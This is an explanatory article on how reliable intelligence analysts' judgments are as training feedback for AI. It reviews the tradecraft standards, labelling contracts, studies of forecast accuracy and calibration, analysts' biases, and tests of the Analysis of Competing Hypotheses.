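# How reliable intelligence analysts are as a source of feedback for training AI

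## What does it mean to train an AI on analysts' judgments?

Many AI systems learn from the judgments of people who label training examples and grade the system's output. Almost anyone can judge ordinary material, such as photographs of street signs, but developers turn to experts for specialised material. For military and political secrets, those experts include intelligence analysts, who draw written or numerical judgments from intelligence for decision-makers. A rater is anyone who supplies feedback, meaning the labels, scores, probabilities or preferences that developers use to train or test an AI system. Analysts' feedback is hard to evaluate because the answers to the questions they work on often arrive late or never.

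In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes how decision-makers delegate sensing and sense-making to an intelligence service because they cannot do it all themselves. A military planner, for example, cannot go and look at an enemy's missiles. Collectors do the sensing, using satellites, intercepted messages and recruited sources, and analysts do the sense-making. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, considers sense-making central to the analyst's job, in which analysts detect patterns, weigh competing interpretations, decide how confident to be, and build consensus while bringing dissent into the open.

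In a hypothetical case, an analyst sees a new site in satellite images of a remote valley, with a double fence, four low buildings behind earth banks, and a road with curves wide enough for long vehicles. To judge whether it is a missile depot, she compares it with depots she knows and considers what else could look like this, perhaps an ordinary ammunition store or a mine's stock of explosives. She also reads any relevant reports from human sources and intercepts. Then she writes a paragraph stating that the site is likely a missile depot, and a commander or diplomat acts on it.

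### Four kinds of feedback from one question

The simplest feedback an analyst could give is an object label. She draws a box around a vehicle in the image and marks it "missile transporter". In supervised learning, a model predicts what each box in a large set of images contains, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the labels. The model's only information about the vehicle is the image and the name a person gave it. Peter Kant, who runs a labelling company, said in Axios' *Neurodivergent workers' AI edge* (2024) that people also check the model's results: after training on checked images with and without Russian fighter jets, the model searches for jets, and people review what it found.

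She could also give a probability, such as 70%, that the site is a depot. The model produces its own probability *p*, and training reduces the squared gap (*p* − 0.70)². If three analysts answer 50%, 70% and 90%, the total squared gap is smallest when *p* is their mean, 70%. The model therefore learns the analysts' average opinion, whether or not the site is a depot. If an inspector got inside, developers could replace 0.70 with 1 if it is a depot or 0 if it isn't.

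A reviewer might instead score a report on the site, giving it three marks out of four for its treatment of sources. Such scores follow a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what earns each mark. Developers can give the rubric to a second AI model, compare its marks with the reviewers', and then let it grade far more drafts than people could read. Its marks can serve as a reward, the number that training is meant to increase.

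Most published tests of this arrangement come from related fields. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), human experts judged AI-drafted reports on hacking threats by criteria that included accuracy, clarity and proper attribution of sources. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) compared an AI grader's scores on a five-point scale with those of veteran staff at security operations centres, which watch company networks for attacks. The researchers used a private collection of real reports because they knew of no public one, and added ten reports written by an AI model. Both studies relied on cyber-security experts, so applying their results to how intelligence analysts would score reports, or how well a machine would match those scores, is an extrapolation.

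The remaining kind of feedback is a preference. An AI system writes two drafts about the site, and the analyst picks the better one. Developers use thousands of such choices to train a reward model, which gives each draft a score *r*. Under the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers draft A to draft B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance. The reward model then scores new drafts in the analyst's place to train the writing model. The analyst's choice doesn't show whether either draft is right. She may have picked the better-argued of two drafts that both wrongly describe an explosives store as a missile depot.

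### Truth, error and agreement

Ground truth is the fact or outcome against which someone could score a judgment, in this case what the buildings contain. When it is missing, developers score judgments by a proxy standard instead, such as coherence, agreement with peers or quality of reasoning.

Analysts' judgments can be wrong because of bias or noise, which call for different remedies. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and noise is unsystematic variation between raters, or within one rater, judging the same case. Suppose the evidence on the valley warrants a probability of 60%, but analysts in the office average 70% because they missed a depot last year and are now wary. Their answers vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15 points. One analyst's expected squared error is then 10² + 15² = 325. Averaging nine analysts whose noise is independent reduces it to 10² +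 15²/9 = 125, but adding more analysts can't bring it below 100 because they all share the ten-point bias. Aggregation, which combines several raters' judgments into one training target or one distribution, is therefore good at reducing noise but leaves shared bias unchanged.

Reliability means consistency. Inter-rater reliability measures how consistently different raters give the same answer to the same case, whether or not that answer is right. For numerical scores, researchers often report it as an intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 is perfect agreement. Validity is whether a measure captures what its users want it to capture. Ten analysts who learned from the same manual might all wrongly call the site a depot, and their reliability would still be perfect. Report scores can also be reliable but not valid, for example if reviewers agree on how polished a report is when the agency wanted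 them to judge its reasoning.

A single outcome rarely shows whether 70% was a good answer, so probabilities have to be assessed over many cases, for both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If an analyst is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the sites she gives 70% should prove to be depots. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that occur than to those that do not. An analyst can have either without the other. Suppose 30 of 100 suspicious sites are depots. An analyst who gives every site 30% is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A colleague who gives every depot 60% and every other site 40% discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because all of her 60% sites are depots and none of her 40% sites are. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated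 probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, reflects both qualities, and lower is better. The first analyst scores 0.21 and the second 0.16.

A compartment is a body of classified information open only to named people, whatever their general clearance. Provenance is the record of which sources a judgment rests on. If one analyst has read an intercepted message about warheads and her colleague lacks access to the compartment that holds it, she may answer 90% and he 60% without either making a mistake. Someone who sees only the two numbers, and not their provenance, would take the gap for noise.

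### The tradecraft standards

US intelligence agencies have official criteria for a good report, and these are the natural rubric for an AI grader. After the attacks of September 2001 and the false assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress passed a reform act in 2004. The act created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies and required regular reviews of their finished reports. According to *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024), the act first codified four tradecraft standards, and ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203 raised the number to eight in 2007 and nine in 2015.

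The 2015 text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards, which analysts know by one-word names:

1. Sourcing: describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
2. Uncertainty: express and explain the uncertainty in major judgments.
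3. Distinguishing: keep the underlying intelligence apart from assumptions and judgments.
4. Alternatives: assess other plausible hypotheses.
5. Relevance: address what matters to the customer, and the implications.
6. Logic: argue clearly and coherently.
7. Consistency: explain how judgments have changed or why they stand.
8. Accuracy: make the most accurate judgments possible.
9. Visual: use images, maps and charts where they help.

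The uncertainty standard is the most directly relevant to training data because it ties words to numbers. "Almost no chance" means 1–5%, "very unlikely" 5–20%, "unlikely" 20–45%, "roughly even chance" 45–55%, "likely" 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. A developer could convert the words in old reports to probabilities, but would lose some information. "Likely a missile depot" might mean 56% or 79%, and using the midpoint would erase that difference. Analysts also state their confidence, meaning how good they think the basis for the judgment is, and the directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A single number in a training set would leave out the confidence level.

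To meet the directive's standard of accuracy, analysts must make the best judgments that the available information permits and must not dodge hard calls to avoid being wrong. A reviewer can assess much of that from the report itself, without knowing whether the judgments are true. A careful report that turns out to be wrong may deserve a higher mark than a lucky guess, so a model trained on such marks learns to produce reports that look sound to reviewers.

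According to Bishop, evaluators at ODNI and in the agencies already grade samples of reports on a four-point scale for each of the standards. The scale did not appear to be publicly available when van Gelder criticised it in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019), and having a scale does not ensure that two evaluators would give the same marks. Bishop also describes a team of editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, who tagged each of their text edits with the standard it served. The team wanted to measure the editors' effect on quality and saw that the tags could help coach analysts. The tagged edits would also give a developer pairs of worse and better sentences, with the reason for each change.

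### Who supplies the feedback now

Object labels have the fullest public record and the most money behind them. On September 30, 2024, NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, its largest labelling effort to date, with a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years. The contract supports Maven, a programme that uses computer vision to find, classify and track objects in imagery and video, and the contract also covers language processing. NGA awarded it in September 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, a company founded in 2020. The award became public that November, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025), and has an initial three-year period and one four-year option. The ceiling only limits orders, so it is weak evidence of how much labelling the government will buy.

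Most people who do this work are professional labellers. Enabled Intelligence and Melwood, an organisation that serves people with disabilities, set up a bootcamp in geospatial labelling as part of a plan to train 100 annotators. Data Center Knowledge describes a 25-year-old labeller at Enabled Intelligence who found the task routine within months. A labeller decides what is in the picture, such as the trucks and fences in the invented case, and the analyst needs those labels as a starting point for deciding what the picture means.

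In practice the two jobs overlap. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told the Washington AI Network Podcast (2023) that training the machine takes "the best in the business", people who know from long experience what normal activity looks like and what is out of place. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* sets out plans to get better at converting analysts' structured observations into labels and to have analysts give models more feedback. It gives no figures on how accurate either group's labels are.

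Public statements about AI in written analysis concern how analysts will use it more than how it is trained. On April 9, 2026, Michael Ellis, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against tradecraft standards. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that he also said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking, and that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, called that report "fully autonomous", a stronger description than Defense One's. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. In June, the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said people would still choose the direction,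 according to the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026).

A tool that checks drafts against the standards needs some model of a good draft, and evaluators' past scores are an obvious source. This is an inference from how AI graders work elsewhere; the reports of Ellis's speech do not describe the method. Pfaff thinks current policy and tradecraft are not equipped to settle how analysts should validate a machine's judgments. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief lists the same problem among the practical questions analysts now face, along with how much confidence to place in a machine's insights.

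### How this differs from crowd labelling

Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024) compares labelling to the website test in which users pick out the squares that show a motorcycle. The comparison fits spotting a truck in a satellite image better than judging what the truck is for. A developer who doubts a motorcycle label can look at the picture, or pay twenty more people to label it and take the majority answer. The truck's purpose is harder to check, because nobody outside the fence can see into the buildings in the valley. The truth may come out in ten years, after a defection or a war, or it may never come out because the owners emptied the site first.

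The developer also can't easily add twenty more raters. The intercept that moved one analyst to 90% is held in a classified compartment, so a rater without access to it would be judging different evidence. Any plan to train models on classified data has the same problem. Few people have the clearance, the access and years of experience looking at depots. NGA had about 14,500 staff of all kinds in 2023, and Whitworth said that the number assigned to interpreting imagery had not grown substantially in 15 years, while the volume of imagery had. For a question as narrow as the one about the valley, the qualified raters might be three people who work in the same office and have read each other's reports.

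## How accurate are analysts' real forecasts when the outcome becomes known?

Some of the questions analysts work on are later answered by events, such as an election or the collapse of a ceasefire, and anyone with the old report can then check what it predicted. Intelligence agencies have seldom done this. National Intelligence Estimates are the US agencies' most authoritative joint reports. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), the CIA's Abbot Smith wrote that he had once tried to work out a batting average for them, but that it "proved to be impossible". *How good is your batting average?* (Marchio, 2016) describes other early attempts.

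*Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) reports objections that analysts were still raising four decades after Smith. Some said that hedged forecasts contain no definite prediction to score. Others said that a government may act on a warning and prevent the event, making a good forecast look like a false alarm. The researchers replied that this second effect could be measured, for instance by asking independent judges which forecasts had influenced events. They found no sign of it in their own small sample.

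### The Canadian forecasts

The fullest tests come from Canada, where Alan Barnes directed the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, the government's strategic analysis unit. His analysts recorded the number each probability word stood for, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". These numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports. Barnes was already tracking the outcomes of the forecasts when he met David Mandel, a behavioural scientist, who writes in Policy Options that he offered to do the statistics.

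Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. In a typical forecast, the analyst gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. In 94% of cases, the analyst had given a probability above 50% to something that happened or below 50% to something that didn't.

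A second measure, the area under the ROC curve, was 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. It is the chance that analysts gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that occurred than to a randomly chosen one that did not, counting ties as half. The area was 0.951 for senior analysts and 0.909 for junior ones. It was 0.966 for forecasts that expert coders rated as easier and 0.913 for those they rated as harder.

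The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. On average, their probabilities were 7.6 percentage points closer to 50% than their knowledge warranted. The median gap was 10.6 points for harder forecasts and 4.4 for easier ones, and 7.1 points for forecasts that mattered more to policy and 4.4 for those that mattered less. This is unusual, because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions, and *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found overconfidence in a survey of 1,894 national security officials.

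Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability made the analysts cautious, because they had to defend each assessment to managers and sceptical readers. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't compare them with less accountable analysts. A manager reviewed each Canadian forecast, and colleagues often commented on it, so the scores reflect the office's work more than any one analyst's. A probability that an analyst enters when labelling training data gets no such review, and may be worse or differently biased.

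### What the Brier score is made of

The Canadian forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.074, where answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Mandel and Barnes split the score into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration

Let *ō* be the share of all the events that occurred. For each point *k* on the analysts' nine-point scale, let *N*ₖ be the number of forecasts, *f*ₖ the stated probability and *o*ₖ the share of those events that occurred. With *N* forecasts in all, the parts are:

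- variance = *ō*(1 − *ō*)
- discrimination = (1/*N*) Σ *N*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *ō*)²
- calibration = (1/*N*) Σ *N*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

The Canadian analysts' score was 0.074, which is the variance (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). The variance is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the overall rate. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts sort events into groups that occur at different rates, and here it removes 76% of the variance. Calibration error measures how far the probability given to each group is from the rate at which its events occurred. Perfect calibration would have improved the score by only 0.016, so nearly all of the analysts' advantage over the overall rate came from telling likely events from unlikely ones. By the same measure, the forecasts of the best political experts in an earlier long-running study by the psychologist Philip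 Tetlock explained about 20% of the variance, and his experts were overconfident.

### Were the questions easy?

Most countries do not start a war in any given six months, and a forecaster who knows only that can look skilled. The way analysts word their forecasts can exaggerate this apparent skill. Suppose that 10 of 100 governments will fall this year, and a forecaster with no idea which ones gives each a 10% chance of falling. Her Brier score is 0.09 and her discrimination is zero. If half of the questions instead ask whether the government will survive, she answers 90% to those, still with no idea which governments will fall. Her Brier score stays at 0.09, but the variance of the outcomes rises to 0.25 and her discrimination to 0.16. Her forecasts now explain 64% of the variance, and the area under her ROC curve is 0.90.

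The forecasts Mandel and Barnes studied included both kinds of wording, so some of the measured discrimination could come from analysts knowing that things usually stay the same. How much depends on how often the analysts forecast change and how often change occurred.

In a later and larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes examined whether easy questions explained the analysts' accuracy. They extracted 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them after translating the probability words into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. The key judgments, which a report singles out as most important, were as accurate as the rest. Forecasts of 5% or less and 95% or more, which ought to be the easy ones, discriminated less well than those in between. The whole set also did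 far better than several guessing strategies, even when Mandel and Barnes set every unscorable forecast to 50%.

These results make it unlikely that trivial forecasts account for the good scores. They don't show how much the analysts knew that an attentive newspaper reader did not. To measure that, someone would have to ask informed outsiders the same questions at the same time.

### American estimates of nuclear intentions

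In the late 1950s, US agencies had to predict which countries would seek nuclear weapons, a question on which the status quo was a less obvious guide. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored 199 testable judgments from National Intelligence Estimates written between 1957 and 1966. Close to 80% were correct, but the early estimates were much less accurate than the later ones. According to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, 39% of judgments were correct in 1957, 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960.

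Calibration improved just as sharply. In the 1957–58 Estimates, only six of the 17 judgments that Miller put at 75% proved right, and only six of the 14 stated as certain. From 1960 to 1966, 76% of the judgments put at 75% proved right, as did 94% of those stated as certain. The early errors were mostly false alarms about countries such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden.

Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures, and tests several other explanations. New spy satellites arrived in 1959, but they mostly photographed countries other than those on which the Estimates improved. The board that supervised the Estimates still had eight of its 13 members from 1957 in both 1958 and 1960, so turnover there does not explain the improvement. Analysts did not start using vaguer language either.

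The Estimates normally looked ten years ahead, so most of the forecasts from 1957 had not yet come due in 1960. If analysts had learned from failure by then, they learned from the few judgments that had failed early or that concerned a country's present intentions. The 199 judgments are also far from independent, because the same countries recur across Estimates, with West Germany and Japan accounting for 20 judgments each.

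### Reports against a prediction market

Most US reports express likelihood only in words. To score such forecasts, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, asked several people to read a document and write down the probability its wording implied, regardless of their own beliefs. They used 14 documents, of which two were declassified key judgments from National Intelligence Estimates and the rest came from the commercial publishers Stratfor and Jane's. The inferred probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, differing from the observed frequencies by an average of 11 percentage points, but they were poor at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't.

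The researchers attribute the poor discrimination to writers leaving out the obvious and describing what they expect to happen, which puts most published forecasts between 70% and 90%. Someone who made 100 perfectly calibrated forecasts and published only the ten nearest 75% would seem to have almost no discrimination. Two offices with equally good analysts could get very different scores because one publishes its easy forecasts and the other doesn't.

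Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used the same approach on 41 sensitive reports that represented the consensus of expert analysts from several agencies. They compared the reports with a prediction market on a classified network, where intelligence staff used points instead of money to buy and sell shares in possible events, and the price served as a probability. They drew 99 questions from the reports and posted them on the market. Five experienced analysts who took no part in the market read the reports, though no question had answers from all five. Each reader gave a personal probability before reading the report, then estimated the probability the report implied. They then gave a second estimate of the implied probability that allowed for later events, and finally an updated personal probability.

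The market's probabilities were off by 0.302 on average and the reports' by 0.416. The market had newer information, because its questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But its advantage in accuracy was smallest where the delay was longest, and when readers of the reports were allowed to account for later events, the reports' average error fell only to 0.394.

Mandel (2019, *Too soon to tell*) objected that this was an unfair test of the reports, because a reader who has just written down 60% as her own view will find it hard to ignore that number when interpreting a report. The readers' own probabilities and those they imputed to the reports had a correlation of 0.52. Mandel also calculated Brier scores for the readers' own forecasts, which the original article had not reported. In the table, the absolute errors are from Stastny and Lehner and the Brier scores are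 from Mandel.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.302 | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading | 0.371 | 0.194 |
| Report, as readers understood it | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Report, allowing for later events | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Readers' own view after reading | not given | 0.150 |

On the Brier score, analysts working alone did as well as the market before they opened the report and perhaps better afterwards, though that difference could be due to chance. The absolute errors favour the market, but they are a poor measure of accuracy because they reward exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a smaller absolute error by answering 100%, but her expected Brier score is best if she answers 70%.

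Part of Mandel's objection is too strong. A reader's personal view of an event's probability and their interpretation of the forecast will usually be correlated even if the reader is scrupulous, because both respond to how likely the event is. A better baseline is the correlation between one reader's personal view and a different reader's interpretation, which averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader. So the readers' own views did influence their interpretations, but explain only a modest part of them.

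The larger problem is that readers interpreted the same wording very differently. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more. The experiment therefore can't show that the market was more accurate than the analysts who wrote the reports, because nobody recorded the analysts' own probabilities. It does measure the quality of the labels a developer would get by asking people to turn old reports into numbers, and that quality was poor. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, likewise found that the Canadian forecasts became substantially less accurate when readers relied on their own interpretations of the probability words.

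The probabilities from both the reports and the market were also too high overall. When readers' average interpretation of a report was around 70%, only a third of the events occurred. About 18 of the 99 events happened, so a forecaster who answered 18% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, better than the market's, though nobody could have known that rate in advance. The way the researchers built the questions may have contributed. In their made-up example, a passage about a growing risk of widespread violence becomes a question about whether a clash will kill at least 100 people within a week. The writer could be right about the risk even if no such clash happened.

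We can't tell from either side's numbers whether markets beat conventional analysis. Market participants chose their own questions, decided when to update, and got clear feedback, none of which is normal for an analyst writing a report. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) finds that US agencies have not made markets a regular part of their reporting, and uses interviews with national security professionals to examine why.

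### Who decided what had happened

Even when an outcome is known, someone has to judge whether it matches the forecast. In the first Canadian study, two experts from outside the division did this. They judged separate sets of forecasts, apart from 50 that both judged, and they agreed on 90% of those 50. The article does not state whether they could see the analysts' probabilities. An expert who knows that an analyst called an alliance "almost certain" to fail may be more likely to count a quarrel as a failure, which would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

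Barnes, who ran the division under study, also took part in the coding. He decided which analysts counted as senior and reviewed the experts' ratings of difficulty and importance. His role affects the comparisons between groups more than the overall scores. If the experts knew the outcomes when they rated difficulty, failed forecasts could have seemed harder to them.

Excluding the ambiguous outcomes made little difference. When Mandel and Barnes included them with partial scores, the Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090.

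Lehner and colleagues took more care over blinding. Their judges saw a list of events in the past tense that didn't show whether the document had predicted them, and agreed with each other 79% of the time. Agreement was lower partly because of questions such as whether outsiders had been a "major driver" of violence in Iraq. Stastny and Lehner let the market's administrators decide the outcomes. The administrators had detailed written rules for 71 of the questions and used their discretion for the other 28. Mandel points out that nobody checked whether a second judge would have agreed.

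Miller checked the nuclear judgments against a scholarly record of which states had pursued nuclear weapons. Using another scholar's record lowered the overall share of correct judgments to 75%, but accuracy still rose from 49% in the 1950s to 83% in the 1960s. The improvement between those decades is therefore more certain than the exact overall share.

The studies also disagree about the direction of analysts' errors. The Canadians were underconfident, while the analysts who wrote the Estimates in 1957–58 were far too confident. Lehner and colleagues found slight overconfidence in their first test, which used ten documents. Even within one field, the bias can depend on the case. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, concludes that agencies did not habitually inflate the risk of proliferation unless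 they expected an arms race. The Canadian division was unusual because its manager required analysts to put numbers on their forecasts and checked them against events. Its scores show what analysts can achieve, but they are weak evidence of how analysts perform in an office that keeps no records.

### Correcting timid probabilities

Underconfidence has the advantage that arithmetic can undo much of it. Mandel and Barnes replaced each stated probability *f* with

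*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

The formula amounts to raising the odds to the power *a*. If the exponent *a* is 1, the probabilities don't change. Above 1 they move towards 0 or 100%, and below 1 they move towards 50%. For example, a stated 75% is odds of 3 to 1. With *a* = 2.2, the odds become 3^2.2, or about 11.2 to 1, which is a probability of 11.2/12.2, or about 92%. The same calculation changes 60% to 71% and 25% to 8%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

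Mandel and Barnes tried values of *a* from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 gave the best calibration. It cut the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 points to 4.2. Discrimination is unchanged, because the formula keeps the forecasts in the same order and the same groups. The Brier score would fall from 0.074 to about 0.060. The formula could not do the same for a forecaster who cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones, because it cannot supply the knowledge she lacks.

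They also tested a version that rounds each result to the nearest point on the office's scale, so that 75% becomes 90% and 90% becomes 100%. It worked almost as well for calibration. The unrounded numbers would be safer as training labels, because rounding would train the model to treat events the analysts thought 90% likely as certain.

None of these studies trained a model, so it is an inference that corrected forecasts would work as training labels. That inference seems sound when the correction suits the people whose forecasts it changes. The Canadian formula would have made the nuclear judgments of 1957–58 worse, turning 75% into 92% for events that occurred 35% of the time and doubling the squared calibration error. A correction fitted to those early judgments would have worsened the calibration of the judgments from 1960 onwards, which were already well calibrated. Mandel and Barnes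 advise other organisations to study their own record before making their forecasts more extreme. They chose the formula's exponent and measured the improvement on the same 1,514 forecasts, so even their own office might see a smaller gain on new ones.

A developer would need many resolved forecasts, including some held back to test the correction and new ones added over time in case the analysts change. If an analyst's 75% forecasts come true 75% of the time in the long run, the share that comes true in ten independent cases will typically differ from 75% by about 14 points, which is most of the gap between 75% and 92%. With 50 cases, the typical difference is about six points. The Canadian analysts averaged roughly 100 forecasts each over the study, spread across nine points on the scale, which is enough for a rough personal correction at best. Pooling the office's forecasts gives a firmer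 estimate of *a*, but assumes that all the analysts are equally underconfident.

The outcomes used to fit the exponent also have to come from the same kind of question it will be applied to. About a quarter of the judgments in the Canadian reports explained past or current events, and Mandel and Barnes did not score those. A judgment about whether the buildings in the valley are a missile depot is of this kind, so an exponent fitted to forecasts of wars and elections may not suit it.

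## Which biases do analysts bring, and can training reduce them?

Outsiders can't check an analyst's judgment about the valley, but researchers can test how well people judge present facts by asking questions whose answers the researchers have already looked up. Friedman did this with 1,894 national security officials studying at four military colleges. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and about 73% were active-duty military. The civilians included staff from foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. Each survey had 30 to 40 questions, such as how likely it was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials made 63,130 of these judgments between 2015 and 2023.

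Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they claimed certainty by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their mean Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

The statements that the officials rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something about the subjects. But their overconfidence cancelled out the value of that knowledge, and 96% of them would have scored better by moving every answer towards 50%. Working in national security did little to protect them from overconfidence. Online crowd workers took the same survey as one of the American cohorts, and the statements they rated 80% likely were true 55% of the time, the same as for the officials overall.

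### Leaning towards yes

The officials were also too ready to believe the statements they were given. Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and gave each person only one version of each. For example, some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%. The total was above 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

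Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with what a questioner proposes. Either tendency could affect analysts' answers on a labelling form that includes the question "Is this a missile depot?" but no questions about the alternatives.

Wording can also change which of two options people prefer. Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave 30 problems about risky choices to intelligence agents, college students and older adults. In one, a disease threatens 600 people. One version offers a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone. The other offers a choice between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody dies. The options are the same in both versions, but people tend to take the certain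 option when the wording is about lives saved and to gamble when it is about deaths. The agents switched more than the students did, and they were more confident in their choices.

The researchers think the agents were more biased because experienced people rely more on the gist of a situation ("some people are saved") than on the exact numbers. When they changed the experiment to test this explanation, the students became as biased as the agents.

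This finding is doubtful evidence about analysts. There were only 36 agents, and *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students* (Jarrett, 2013) reports that 77% of them were special agents and 16% were administrative staff. The older adults were also chosen to resemble the students, so the agents may have differed from both groups in ways unrelated to intelligence work. If analysts share the bias, their preference between two draft warnings could depend on whether a form describes the attacks each would catch or the attacks each would miss.

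### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

US agencies have tried to reduce bias mainly by teaching analysts to reason in set steps. The 2004 reform act required them to use such methods, known as structured analytic techniques. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised to stop analysts from favouring evidence for what they already believe. An analyst using it on the valley would:

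1. List the possible explanations, such as a missile depot, an ammunition store and a mine's stock of explosives.
2. List the evidence, and draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence.
3. Rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove the evidence that fits every explanation about equally well.
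5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column, and treat the explanation with the least evidence against it as the most likely.
6. Check whether the answer depends on a few doubtful items, and list future signs that would support or undermine it.

Adding up only the negative ratings can produce odd results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The method ranks the second hypothesis as more likely because its negative ratings total −1 rather than −2, and it ignores the four pieces of evidence that strongly fit the first. The method also doesn't account for how common each explanation was to begin with. If ammunition stores vastly outnumber missile depots, an analyst should start by expecting an ammunition store.

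The same researchers tested the method on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them learned it in a half-day session and then used it to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The others worked on the same problem in whatever way they liked. The analysts knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also had twelve facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the best answer is the tribe with 30% of the population, which has a 46% chance of being his.

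Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) didn't help. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) report in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that 36% of the analysts who used it chose the right tribe, compared with 33% of those who didn't. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The probabilities that analysts gave to the four tribes were off by an average of 26 percentage points in the ACH group and 21 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

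Few analysts used ACH as taught, which was part of the problem. Only five of the 25 relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, and nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table. But following the steps exactly would not have made them account for the tribes' sizes. Only three of the 25 analysts who used ACH took the sizes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who didn't use it. An analyst who weighed all twelve facts perfectly but ignored the sizes would have picked the smallest tribe and given it a 36% chance, when the correct figure is 8%.

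The analysts who used ACH were much better than the others at rating how useful each fact was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others. However, this made no apparent difference to the accuracy of their probabilities. ACH might still be worth using for a developer who wants labels that mark which evidence matters.

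Both groups also gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% with ACH and 154% without. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) describes the ACH group as significantly more prone to this error, but the original analysis found no statistically significant difference between the totals. When the same analysts gave probabilities that the man was friendly and that he was hostile, their answers added up to about 100%. Friedman's officials did worse with two opposite possibilities, perhaps because each official saw only one. Showing raters all the alternatives therefore seems to help when there are two, but with four or more, the form may also have to require that the probabilities total 100%.

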